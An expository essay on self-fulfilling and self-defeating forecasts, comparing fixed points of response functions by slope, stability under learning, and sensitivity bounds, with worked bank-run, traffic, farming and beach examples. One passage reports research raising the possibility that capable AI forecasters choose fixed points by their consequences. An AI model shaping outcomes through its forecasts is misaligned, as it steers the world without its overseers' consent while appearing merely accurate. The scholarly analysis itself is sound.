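# Forecasts whose outcomes are insensitive to small changes in the forecast

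## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People who hear a forecast about themselves may act on it. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, some depositors will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If a navigation service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Social scientists call the bank forecast self-fulfilling and the traffic forecast self-defeating. Philosophers call both "reflexive predictions." Machine learning researchers, whose recommendation and scoring systems affect users in the same way, use the term "performative prediction."

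When an outcome depends on the forecast, more than one forecast of the same event may be correct. A newspaper that gives a bank run a 10% chance could be right, but it could also have been right if it had published 90% instead. One proposal for choosing between such forecasts is to prefer those where a small change in the published number would barely change the outcome, and to count only those as "fundamental". In ordinary use, fundamentals are the facts that would determine an outcome apart from anyone's expectations about it. The proposed definition is not established in economics or any other field. It combines ideas from several literatures and builds on the older question of whether a forecast that changes events can be correct at all.

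### The case against public forecasting, and the reply

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning work on forecasts that change their outcomes, discusses the 1928 thesis of Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting work, and he thought the same problem affected predictions about the social world in general.

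A forecaster who expects the public to react to a figure of 70% can predict the result of that reaction and publish that number instead. But the public will react to the new number too, which calls for another correction, and so on without end.

Two papers from 1954 offered a solution. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot because the forecaster keeps them to himself. They asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model as a market for an ordinary commodity. The price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, which in turn depends on the public forecast. The market's equations reduce to p = R(P), where P is the published forecast of the price and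 p is the price that results. A correct public forecast is a P for which R(P) = P, and Grunberg and Modigliani showed that one exists whenever R is continuous and bounded.

The response function R gives the outcome that follows when a particular forecast is published. For an event that either happens or does not, the function is usually written f. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, the event's actual probability is then f(p). A forecast with f(p) = p is correct once published, and mathematicians call it a fixed point. Machine-learning papers call its counterpart "performatively stable", a confusing name because it does not mean that forecasts that differ from the fixed point will move back toward it.

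Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion in the same year, writing about elections. A published poll can produce a bandwagon, in which voters join the predicted winner, or an underdog effect, in which they rally to the predicted loser. Simon asked whether a pollster could still publish a correct figure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument as a drawing. The published forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome agree on the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. A second line shows the outcome that follows each forecast. It starts at any point on the left edge, where the forecast is 0, and ends at any point on the right edge, where the forecast is 1. If this line is unbroken and stays within the square, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and the forecast comes true wherever they meet.

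The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem therefore implies that the gap is zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts made of several numbers.

A public forecast can be correct even if repeated corrections would never lead to it. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to mean that public prediction works provided that successive corrections converge on some value. They called this a tempting mistake. Suppose an underdog effect is so strong that publishing a forecast of p produces an outcome of f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who publishes 70% sees 30%, corrects to 30%, sees 70%, and can continue this way forever. Yet a forecast of 50% is exactly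 right the first time anyone publishes it, and a forecaster who knows f can find this fixed point without making any corrections.

The curve is hard to know, though. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know every equation of the market and also how much suppliers will believe the forecast, since a half-believed forecast has a different response function and so a different fixed point. A correct public forecast may therefore exist even if no one can find it. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can arrive at accurate predictions by publishing forecasts and observing what follows, with no advance knowledge of how people respond. Because the algorithm learns from repeated forecasts, it is more useful to a hospital that scores thousands of patients than to someone forecasting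 one election.

Critics also challenged the assumption of continuity. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem was misplaced and that the real burden of his proof was sociological. John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. He has a point about small committees. If seven people vote, the result is always a whole number of sevenths, so it changes in jumps as the forecast changes and may never equal the forecast. With millions of voters who change their minds at different forecasts, the jumps are so small that the best forecast is almost exactly right. If the forecast is a probability, the probability of the outcome can vary smoothly with it even though each person's choice is all or nothing,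 as long as nobody knows exactly which forecast would change each person's choice.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may pick the number at random does not need continuity. In an extreme invented case, an event is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise, so no single number is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 50% will publish forecasts that average 49.5%, and the event will happen half the time.

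Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found a more serious limit. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Simon's pencil argument guarantees a correct forecast for a bounded number on a continuous curve, but the guarantee does not automatically extend to everything an economist might want to forecast. Grunberg, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), still held that most self-defeating public predictions have, in principle, at least one correct version, and the argument allows for more than one.

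### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

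The formula is invented for this example and does not describe a real bank. The product of the three brackets is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the only fixed points, where f(p) equals p. Any other forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0 leads to a run with probability 8.1%, so the curve starts above the diagonal. It crosses the diagonal at 0.1 and stays below it until 0.6 (a forecast of 30% leads to a probability of 24.6%). It is above the diagonal again from 0.6 to 0.9, where a forecast of 80% leads to 82.1%, and ends slightly below it, at 94.6% for a forecast of 100%.

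The three fixed points differ in their slope. The slope f′(p) is the derivative of the response function, and it tells how far the outcome moves per unit of change in the published forecast. The slopes below come from differentiating the formula and are not figures from the paper. At a fixed point only one term in the derivative of the triple product survives, so the arithmetic is short:

- At 0.1 the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4.
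- At 0.6 it is 1 − 1.5 × (0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225.
- At 0.9 it is 1 − 1.5 × (0.8)(0.3) = 0.64.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Slope | Probability of a run if the newspaper publishes one point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 10.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.225 | 61.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64 | 90.6% |

Near 60%, then, an extra point in the forecast adds more than a point to the risk of a run, while near 10% it adds less than half a point. (Oesterheld and colleagues describe the curve as monotonic. That is very nearly so: the slope at p = 0 is −0.035, and it turns positive at a forecast of about 0.7%.)

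Palacio-Vera's model helps explain how a response curve could cross the diagonal three times. Each person in the model chooses whether to cooperate or defect by comparing the material gain from defecting with the guilt or shame it would bring, and for many people that guilt depends on how many others they expect to cooperate. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. He uses bank runs as an example of tracker behavior and traffic jams as an example of hermit behavior. A forecast that others will withdraw their money leads trackers to withdraw theirs, so their response curve rises. Among hermits the curve falls, and a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once, so a bank whose depositors were all hermits would have a single correct forecast, and there could be several only if some depositors were trackers.

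### Why accuracy does not choose among them

Suppose many banks have this same curve and the newspaper publishes 90% for each. Nine in ten then suffer a run, and anyone who audits the newspaper's record will find it perfectly calibrated. The record would also have been perfectly calibrated if the newspaper had published 10% for each bank, because one in ten would then have suffered a run.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe self-fulfilling predictions as lacking an error signal. People normally look for a mistake when a prediction fails, but a prediction that makes itself true gives them no reason to look. In one of their examples, a predictive policing system forecasts high crime in a district, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime than they would have otherwise. The recorded figures then match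 the forecast, even if the underlying level of crime never changed. In Palacio-Vera's model, a prediction's accuracy depends even less on the forecaster's insight. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not.

An accurate forecast can also be nearly worthless as information. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose that f(p) = p for every p, so that any published forecast is correct. A forecaster who publishes 50% makes the event as uncertain as a coin toss, and the forecast is accurate. Publishing 0% or 100% would have been equally accurate, and the public would have known what was going to happen.

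A newspaper could choose between fixed points by their consequences and publish 10% because bank runs are bad, but it would then be making policy, even if its forecast was accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the possibility that very capable AI forecasters might likewise pick good fixed points over bad ones. They also say that such systems would ideally not think about influencing the world at all, which conflicts with choosing fixed points by their consequences.

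### Preferring forecasts to which the outcome barely responds

Looking at slopes is attractive because it doesn't require judging whether runs are good or bad. When a forecast is about an event that nobody's behaviour can affect, such as a comet returning next year, f(p) is the same whatever anyone publishes. The response function is then a horizontal line with a slope of zero, and it crosses the diagonal once, at a point determined by the facts of astronomy alone.

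The proposal requires the curve to be flat, like the comet's, but only at the fixed point. A fixed point is insensitive if the slope there is zero, or within some stated tolerance of zero. A slightly different forecast would then have led to about the same outcome. The proposal's reasoning is that something other than the exact number forecast must therefore determine the outcome.

For the newspaper's bank, this at least ranks the three correct forecasts. The 10% forecast comes first, with a slope of 0.4, followed by 90% and then 60%. But 0.4 is well above zero. The curve is flat only at a forecast of about 0.7%, where its slope changes sign, and that forecast is wrong because the probability of a run is then about 8%. On a strict reading, none of the three correct forecasts is fundamental. How often does a response function have a fixed point where it is also flat, or nearly flat?

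An outcome that barely responds to small changes in the forecast might still not be determined by fundamentals in the ordinary sense. A bank's fundamentals include the quality of its loans and the cash it holds, and neither appears in the formula for sensitivity. The curve relating the outcome to the forecast could easily be flat at both ends. Below some level of alarm, hardly any depositor reacts to the forecast. Above some higher level, everyone who is ever going to withdraw is already withdrawing, so a slightly more alarming forecast changes nothing. A calm forecast and an alarming one could then both be insensitive fixed points for a bank with the same loans and the same cash.

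## What insensitivity means, and how it differs from stability

A rule that prefers flat places on the response curve has to specify how flat the curve must be and over how wide a stretch. There are at least four ways to do this, and they classify some fixed points differently. Economists and computer scientists also have tests for whether a fixed point is stable, meaning that forecasts that start near it converge to it. A fixed point is stable if the response curve is flat there, but it can also be stable when 95% of any small change in the forecast passes through to the outcome. Passing a stability test therefore doesn't show that the outcome is insensitive to small changes in the forecast.

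### Four versions of the criterion

Let p* be a fixed point, so that f(p*) = p*. The four versions below have no standard source. They and the arithmetic about them follow from the definition of the slope by elementary calculus.

- Exact: f′(p*) = 0, so the curve is level at the fixed point.
- Approximate: f′(p*) lies between −ε and ε, where ε is a tolerance that the forecaster states beforehand, such as 0.1.
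- Finite-range: every forecast within δ of p* leads to an outcome within η of p*. With δ at 5 percentage points and η at 1, no forecast within 5 points of the correct one can shift the outcome by more than a point.
- Relative: of all the fixed points, take the one whose slope is smallest in absolute size.

The exact version is the simplest, but a slope describes the curve only at a single point and doesn't show how far the flat part extends. Suppose the response function near 50% is f(p) = 0.5 + 1000(p − 0.5)³. Its slope at 50% is zero, and a forecast of 51% leads to an outcome of only 50.1%, but a forecast of 55% leads to 62.5%.

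The exact version also gives the wrong answer when the outcome is the share of a group that does something. Suppose each of a thousand depositors withdraws once the published forecast of withdrawals passes a personal threshold. The curve is then a staircase of small level steps, and the slope at a fixed point on any step is exactly zero. This is true even if the staircase rises nine points for every ten points of forecast, which means the depositors are clearly reacting to the forecast. The finite-range version correctly classes the outcome as sensitive, because a forecast 5 points too high moves it by about 4.5 points.

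The approximate and finite-range versions are closely related on a smooth curve. If the slope stays between −ε and ε at every forecast within δ of p*, the outcome can move by at most εδ from its value at p*, so the finite-range version holds with η = εδ. When η is smaller than δ, the finite-range version also limits where other correct forecasts can be. A correct forecast equals its own outcome, and every forecast within δ of p* leads to an outcome within η of p*, so any correct forecast within δ must also be within η. For example, if every forecast within 10 points of 30% leads to an outcome within 1 point of 30%, there is no other correct forecast between 20% and 29% or between 31% and 40%, though there could still be one at 85%.

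The relative version ranks forecasts by how much they drive their own outcomes, and it put the newspaper's 10% forecast first. It is attractive because it nearly always returns an answer, but this is also a weakness, because the top-ranked forecast may still drive its outcome a great deal. If there is only one fixed point, the relative version picks it however steep the curve is.

The slope at a fixed point is the same whether forecasts and outcomes are written as probabilities, odds or log-odds. Converting probabilities to odds or log-odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others, but the forecast and the outcome are the same number at a fixed point, so small changes in both are stretched by the same factor, which cancels from the slope. The finite-range version does depend on the scale. A range of five percentage points either side is a modest disagreement around 50%, but around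 2% it includes forecasts below zero.

### What a low slope buys

Suppose the correct forecast is 50% and a forecaster publishes 60% by mistake. If the slope is zero, the event still has a 50% probability and the forecast misses by 10 points. If the slope is 0.95, the forecast raises the probability to 59.5% and misses by half a point. In general, a forecast of p* + δ leads to a probability of about p* + f′(p*)δ, so it misses by about (1 − f′(p*))δ.

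A half-point gap between forecast and observed frequency is very hard to detect. For the gap to be twice its standard error, an auditor would need about 100 events at slope zero and about 39,000 at slope 0.95. King and Mertens complained that self-fulfilling predictions lack an error signal. The slope f′ measures how much of that signal is lost, since only a fraction 1 − f′ of the forecaster's error shows up in the record.

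Forecast errors can also be easy to see when the slope isn't zero. If the slope is −2, as it might be for a traffic forecast that drivers use to avoid jams, a forecast 10 points too high misses by 30 points. At slope zero, the miss equals the error, so the forecaster can tell the size of the error from the record. Slopes above 1 are the worst case. At 1.225, a forecast 10 points too high raises the outcome by 12.25 points. The forecast then looks 2.25 points too low, and a forecaster who corrects it towards the outcome moves further from the fixed point.

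When the slope is near zero, the correct forecast also moves by about as much as the facts alone change the probability. Suppose bad news about a bank's loans raises the probability of a run by one point, whatever forecast is published. The correct forecast rises by a point, depositors' reaction to that rise adds f′ points, their reaction to those adds f′² points, and so on. For slopes between −1 and 1, the total is 1 + f′ + f′² + … = 1/(1 − f′). Solving directly for the new fixed point gives the same multiplier at all other slopes except 1. The multiplier is 1 at slope zero and 20 at slope 0.95.

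The same factor appears in the literature. *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2011) uses a model in which a price depends on observable facts and, with a fixed coefficient, on the price people expect. In equilibrium, the effect of each fact is its direct effect divided by one minus that coefficient. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the machine-learning work on this subject, which goes by the same name, gives a version with a biased coin. A visible feature of the coin shifts the chance of heads from 50% by μ, and the forecaster's score θ shifts it by a further εθ. The score that comes true is μ/(1 − ε), but it would be μ if the forecast had no effect on the coin. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the correct forecast is about 64% instead of 60%.

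This is probably the best argument for connecting insensitivity with fundamentals. At slope zero the outcome follows the facts one for one. At slope 0.95 the facts still determine where the fixed point is, but a forecaster who overestimates the whole curve by one point will publish a number 20 points too high (if the slope holds over that range). The 20-point error won't show in the record, because the outcome will fall only one point short of the forecast, as it would after the same misjudgement at slope zero.

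### Repeated forecasting

The simplest test of stability is to publish a forecast, wait for the outcome, publish that outcome as the next forecast, and repeat. If a forecast is a small distance from p*, the next is f′ times that distance away, the one after that f′² times, and so on. The distances shrink if the slope f′ is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range.

Treutlein and Hudson, whose post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, contributed to Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, connect this procedure to how machine-learning engineers retrain models. If an engineer repeatedly fits a forecast to the latest data under any strictly proper scoring rule, each new forecast will equal the outcome probability that the previous forecast produced, because that forecast has the best expected score against the data. Retraining a single forecast is therefore repeated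 forecasting, and it converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and the slope there is less than 1 in absolute value.

Any fixed point that is insensitive within a tolerance below 1 is also iteration-stable, but an iteration-stable fixed point can have a slope far from zero, such as 0.95 or −0.95. The slope determines how quickly a small error shrinks. At a slope of 0.4, the error falls to less than a tenth of its size in three rounds, but at 0.95 this takes 45 rounds. At a slope of zero, the first round removes nearly all of the error, and what remains is roughly proportional to the square of the original error.

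Steep self-defeating forecasts fail the test. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the chance of a jam, the correct forecast is 50%, and the slope is −2. The service publishes 51%, and enough drivers stay away to lower the chance to 48%. If it then publishes each new chance as its next forecast, the chance goes to 54%, 42%, 66% and 18%. After that, the forecasts reach the ends of the scale and alternate between 100% and 0%.

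### Gradual adjustment and E-stability

The navigation service could have avoided this by moving only part of the way. If it publishes p and observes f(p), its next forecast can be p + γ(f(p) − p), where γ is the fraction of the gap it closes. Each round then multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − γ(1 − f′). With a slope of −2, that factor is 1 − 3γ, which lies between −1 and 1 when γ is between 0 and 2/3. At γ = 1/2, the forecast goes from 51% to 49.5% to 50.25% and converges to 50%. At γ = 1/3, it reaches 50% in one step.

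That last case shows that stability does not require insensitivity. The forecaster controls γ and, by choosing it well, can reach the fixed point as fast as if the curve were flat. The drivers remain as sensitive as before, since an extra point in the forecast still lowers the chance of a jam by two points.

If the slope is above 1, no positive γ gives convergence, because 1 − γ(1 − f′) is then greater than 1. So the procedure converges with small enough steps if and only if the slope is below 1, however negative it is. Economists reach the same condition by letting the steps become infinitely small, which turns the procedure into the differential equation dp/dτ = f(p) − p, where τ is a notional time that need not match the calendar. A fixed point is "expectationally stable", or E-stable, if solutions of this equation that start near it converge to it.

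Evans's lecture slides *Adaptive Learning* (2011) describe where the equation comes from. People in an economic model do not know how prices behave, so they forecast like econometricians, using a simple statistical model whose coefficients they estimate from past data. Evans calls this model the perceived law of motion. Their forecasts affect prices, and the rule that prices then follow, the actual law of motion, can differ from the perceived one. The two laws agree in equilibrium, and the equilibrium is E-stable if beliefs that move gradually from the perceived law towards the actual one converge to it.

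When someone forecasts with the average of all past outcomes, the step size γ shrinks over time. Outcome number t moves the average by 1/t of the gap between them, so γ is 1/2 after the second outcome and 1/100 after the hundredth. This is why learners can reach the equilibrium at slopes such as −2, where repeated forecasting fails to converge. Evans and Honkapohja report the corresponding theorem, which several economists proved in the 1980s. In the linear model, beliefs estimated by least squares converge to the equilibrium with probability one if the coefficient on expectations is below 1, and with probability zero if it is above 1. If learners discount old data because they suspect that the economy is changing, their forecasts keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. Evans gives 0.04 as an example of the weight such a learner puts on new data, and with γ that small, a slope as low as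 −48 would still meet the stability condition.

Treutlein and Hudson find the same condition for forecasters that learn by gradient ascent, which moves the forecast in whichever direction improves the score. Most AI systems are trained this way. If the penalty is squared error, the learning rate is r, and the outcome probability is held fixed while computing each step, the forecast changes by 2r(f(p) − p). This is gradual adjustment with γ = 2r. They prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule that meets some smoothness conditions, the forecast converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is below 1 and the steps are small enough. Under a logarithmic score, each step is r(f(p) − p)/(p(1 − p)), so with the same learning rate and the same gap f(p) − p, steps are nearly three times as large at 10% as at 50%.

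The calculation must hold the outcome probability fixed, which programmers call a "stop-gradient". If it included the forecast's own effect on the outcome, the system would move towards the score-maximising forecast, which need not be a fixed point.

### Reasoning to the answer without any practice

Both kinds of learning need repetition. In *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, Guesnerie (1992) asked whether people could instead reach the correct forecast by reasoning alone, if each knows that the others are rational, that the others know this too, and so on without end. He called equilibria that people can reach this way strongly rational, and later economists call this property "eductive stability".

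His example is a market of farmers who must choose their crops before they know the price. In a version with invented numbers, consumers buy 12 − 2p tonnes of wheat at a price of p, and farmers who expect that price grow p tonnes. Nobody buys anything at a price above 6, so no sensible farmer expects a higher price, and the harvest can't exceed 6 tonnes. A harvest of 6 tonnes would sell at a price of 3, so the price can't be below 3. Every farmer can work that out, so the harvest will be at least 3 tonnes and the price at most 4.5. Repeating the reasoning shows that the price must be at least 3.75, then at most 4.125, and the limits close in on 4, the equilibrium price.

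If each farmer responds three times as strongly, the harvest is 3p. An expected price of 6 would then bring in 18 tonnes, more than consumers would take even for free, so further reasoning cannot rule out any price from 0 to 6. The slope of the response function is −0.5 in the first market and −1.5 in the second. Guesnerie shows that the reasoning succeeds in the linear market exactly when the supply response is weaker than the demand response, which makes the slope less than 1 in size. The reasoning produces the same sequence of numbers as repeated forecasting would, but it happens in people's heads and takes no time.

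On a curved response function, the condition on the slope at p* is enough only if people can first rule out prices too far from p*. A government might rule them out with a credible price floor or ceiling. Depositors at the newspaper's bank would need similar help, because they could exclude only risks below 10% and above 90% by reasoning alone.

Guesnerie also compares reasoning with learning, in which each new price forecast is a weighted average of the last forecast and the last price. Farmers can reason their way to the equilibrium from a given price ceiling if and only if forecasts starting at that ceiling converge to it under every weighting. E-stability is weaker, because it requires convergence only when the weight on the last price is small enough.

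Guesnerie's paper contains what may be the strongest argument against requiring a slope of zero. He starts from the case where the harvest doesn't depend on the expected price, so demand alone fixes the price and anyone can predict it. He then shows that sophisticated guessing makes the prediction just as accurate when the harvest does respond to expectations, up to a slope of −1. If the aim is to find outcomes that rational people could foresee, requiring a slope of zero is far stricter than necessary. His result doesn't affect the multiplier or the error signal, which change steadily as the slope moves away from zero.

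### How the tests nest

| Slope at the fixed point | Insensitive within 0.1 | Repeated forecasting, eductive reasoning | Gradual adjustment | Forecast minus outcome when the forecast is 10 points too high | Move in the fixed point when the facts add 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | fails | converges if γ < 2/3 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 0 | yes | succeeds | converges | 10 | 1 |
| 0.4 | no | succeeds | converges | 6 | 1.67 |
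| 0.95 | no | succeeds | converges | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1.225 | no | fails | diverges | −2.25 | −4.4 |

The entries are first-order calculations for small changes, with γ between 0 and 1. The entries for rising slopes extend Guesnerie's argument, because the curve always falls in his single-crop market.

Every fixed point that passes the insensitivity test also passes the other tests, and every one that is stable under repeated forecasting is also stable under gradual adjustment. A fixed point that passes only the relative version of the insensitivity test may fail the others, because that version can select a slope of −2, or even 1.225, if the other fixed points have steeper slopes.

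When a fixed point has a slope above 1, as in the last row, facts that make the event more likely have the odd effect of lowering the correct forecast. For example, worse loans at the newspaper's bank would push the middle forecast below 60%. All of these tests reject such points, so the tests for stability and insensitivity differ on other slopes, such as −2, 0.4 and 0.95.

Economists use E-stability to choose among several equilibria. Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023), in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*, study an economy where the central bank cannot cut interest rates below a floor, which often gives the model more than one equilibrium. They find that at most one of the equilibria that use no unnecessary variables can be E-stable. McCallum (2006), in *E-Stability vis-a-vis Determinacy Results*, argues that no equilibrium is plausible unless it is E-stable. On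 his view, a bubble that is not E-stable can be ruled out as implausible.

Whether an equilibrium can be learned also depends on the learning method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) placed a household run by a neural network in a standard model of monetary and fiscal policy. The household began with no knowledge of the economy and learned from the rewards of its choices. Econometric learners can reach the equilibrium when one of the two policies is active and the other passive, but fail when both are active or both are passive. The neural network learned the equilibria in all these cases. The result of a stability test therefore depends on the learning method as well as the response function, whereas the slope depends only on the response function.

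### A limit on the whole curve

Machine-learning researchers use the word "sensitivity" for something else again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues consider a predictive model with a list of parameters θ, such as the weights in a credit score. Once a bank uses the model, applicants react, and the data follow some distribution D(θ). The researchers call this response ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

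W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the ordinary distance between the two lists of parameters. W₁ is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When the model is a single published probability and the data record whether the event happened, the condition reduces to |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ ε|p − q| for all forecasts p and q, so ε must be at least the steepest slope of f.

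Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε is smaller than the ratio of two constants. The first measures how strongly the loss function curves as the parameters change, and the second measures how much its gradient can shift. For a single forecast under squared error, both constants are 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which means the curve is less steep than the diagonal everywhere.

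This condition implies that there is only one correct forecast, so it can't help anyone choose among several. Between any two correct forecasts, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the average slope is 1 and the curve must be at least that steep somewhere. The newspaper's bank example fails the condition because, although the slope is 0.4 at the 10% forecast, it reaches a maximum of about 1.245 near a forecast of 53%.

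A low bound doesn't guarantee an insensitive fixed point either. A straight line with slope 0.9 satisfies the condition everywhere but is far from flat. A curve can also be flat at its fixed point without satisfying any bound. Suppose doctors intervene with any patient whose published risk is 20% or more, and one patient has a 15% risk without the intervention. Any forecast below 20% leads to an outcome of 15%, so a forecast of 15% is correct and the curve's slope there is zero. If the intervention works, the curve drops suddenly at 20%, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

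Such cut-offs are common. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", and cite documented jumps in medicine, education and online search. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that there may be no stable model when such a jump occurs, just as Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster had no single correct number. Farina and Perdomo also report that when the response is continuous but too strong, a stable model exists but finding one is "PPAD-hard". This means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of fixed-point problems for which no fast method is known. Their solution is again to randomise, this time among several models, which always yields stability on average. If the response is no stronger than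 the threshold at which retraining stops being safe, averaging the parameters of those models gives a single stable one.

The bound differs from a slope in other ways too:

- It ignores direction. A slope of −2 and a slope of 2 both need ε of at least 2, although a forecaster who takes small steps reaches the fixed point in the first case and moves away from it in the second.
- It covers changes in people's features as well as in outcomes. In the credit-scoring simulation that Perdomo and colleagues built, applicants alter things such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, and ε sets how cheaply they can do it. Whether they default does not change.
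- It measures distance between parameters. Two neural networks can have very different weights and make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead, which is closer to the slope of a response function.

A small ε does not by itself guarantee that retraining converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee is lost if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example. A model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the data respond with y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to y times θ. The stable value is θ = 0. But the loss is lowest at θ = −1 whenever y is positive and at θ = 1 whenever y is negative, so retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however small ε is. Retraining is unstable here even though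 the data barely respond to the model, because the loss function has no curvature and a tiny change in the data can therefore cause the largest possible change in the model.

When the loss function curves enough, full retraining and gradient steps are both safe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why gradient steps are safe by comparing the direction the model moves with the direction it would move if the data already came from the stable model. These directions can differ because the current model has shifted the data, but the difference is at most proportional to the model's distance from the stable model. Under the same condition on ε, the angle between them stays below 90 degrees, so with small enough steps the model keeps getting closer to the stable one. The original 2020 theorem needed a stricter limit on ε for gradient steps, but later work showed that the limit for full retraining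 is enough.

### Several forecasts at once

A weather service publishes two numbers about a seaside town: how many people will visit the beach tomorrow, in hundreds, and how warm it will be, in degrees. The temperature takes no notice of either forecast. Visitors ignore the crowd forecast but read the temperature forecast, and each extra degree brings 500 more of them. With several forecasts the slope becomes a matrix, which here is

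[[0, 5], [0, 0]].

The first row means that the crowd size changes by 0 per unit of crowd forecast and by 5 per unit of temperature forecast. The second row means that the temperature doesn't respond to either forecast.

Suppose the service starts with a temperature forecast one degree too high and a correct crowd forecast. The temperature is unaffected, but the crowd is 5 units too large. The service publishes those outcomes as its next forecasts, so the temperature forecast is now correct and the crowd forecast is 5 units too high. Nobody reacts to the crowd forecast, so both outcomes return to their correct values, and the service publishes them the day after. Repeated forecasting converges within two steps from any starting point. The outcomes are still sensitive to the forecasts, because the crowd changes by 5 units for each one-degree change in the temperature forecast.

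With several forecasts, stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix, which are the factors by which it scales errors that keep their direction from one round to the next. Repeated forecasting converges near a fixed point if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and E-stability, as Evans states it, requires their real parts to be below 1. Both eigenvalues of the beach matrix are zero, so it meets both conditions. Sensitivity depends on the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any error, which is 5 for the beach matrix. The difference is easy to miss because, with a single forecast, the two measures are the same except possibly in sign.

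Links between forecasts can also cause instability. Guesnerie extends his farming model to two crops, wheat and corn, whose markets would each have a slope of the same size k on their own. Given suitable limits on prices, farmers can still reach the equilibrium by reasoning if the effect of one crop's price on the supply of the other, measured relative to the demand responses, is smaller than 1 − k. Two markets that are each stable on their own at a slope of −0.6 can therefore be unstable together if farmers switch readily between crops.

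The choice of units, which didn't matter for a single forecast, now affects the result. If the weather service counts visitors in tens of thousands instead of hundreds, the 5 in the matrix becomes 0.05, and the same beach passes a tolerance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are zero in either case. Anyone applying the insensitivity criterion to different kinds of forecasts therefore has to choose the units first, for instance by measuring each quantity relative to its usual day-to-day variation. A different choice could change which fixed point counts as the least sensitive.

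## Whether insensitive fixed points exist

An exactly insensitive fixed point must satisfy two equations, f(p) = p and f′(p) = 0, but there is only one variable, p. A smooth response curve usually crosses the diagonal at a few forecasts and is level at a few others, and there is generally no reason for a forecast to be in both groups. So although every smooth response curve has at least one fixed point, a typical one has no exactly insensitive fixed point.

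### Two equations with one unknown

The newspaper's bank gives an idea of the coincidence required. Differentiating its formula gives

f′(p) = −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p²,

which is zero only once between 0 and 1, at the 0.7% forecast that leads to an 8.1% risk of a run. To bring that point onto the diagonal, something would have to lower the risk of a run by 7.35 percentage points at every forecast. A reduction of 7.3 or 7.4 points would leave a correct forecast with a slope close to zero but not equal to it.

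The same reasoning works for any curve with a finite number of level points. Sliding the curve up or down doesn't change its slopes, so its level points stay at the same forecasts, and each of them lies on the diagonal at just one height of the curve. A curve with five level points therefore has an exactly insensitive fixed point at no more than five of the infinitely many possible heights.

The approximate version is much more forgiving. With a tolerance of 0.1, any reduction in the bank's risk between about 5.3 and 8 points would produce an insensitive fixed point. (It would also be the only correct forecast, because the rest of the curve would then lie below the diagonal.)

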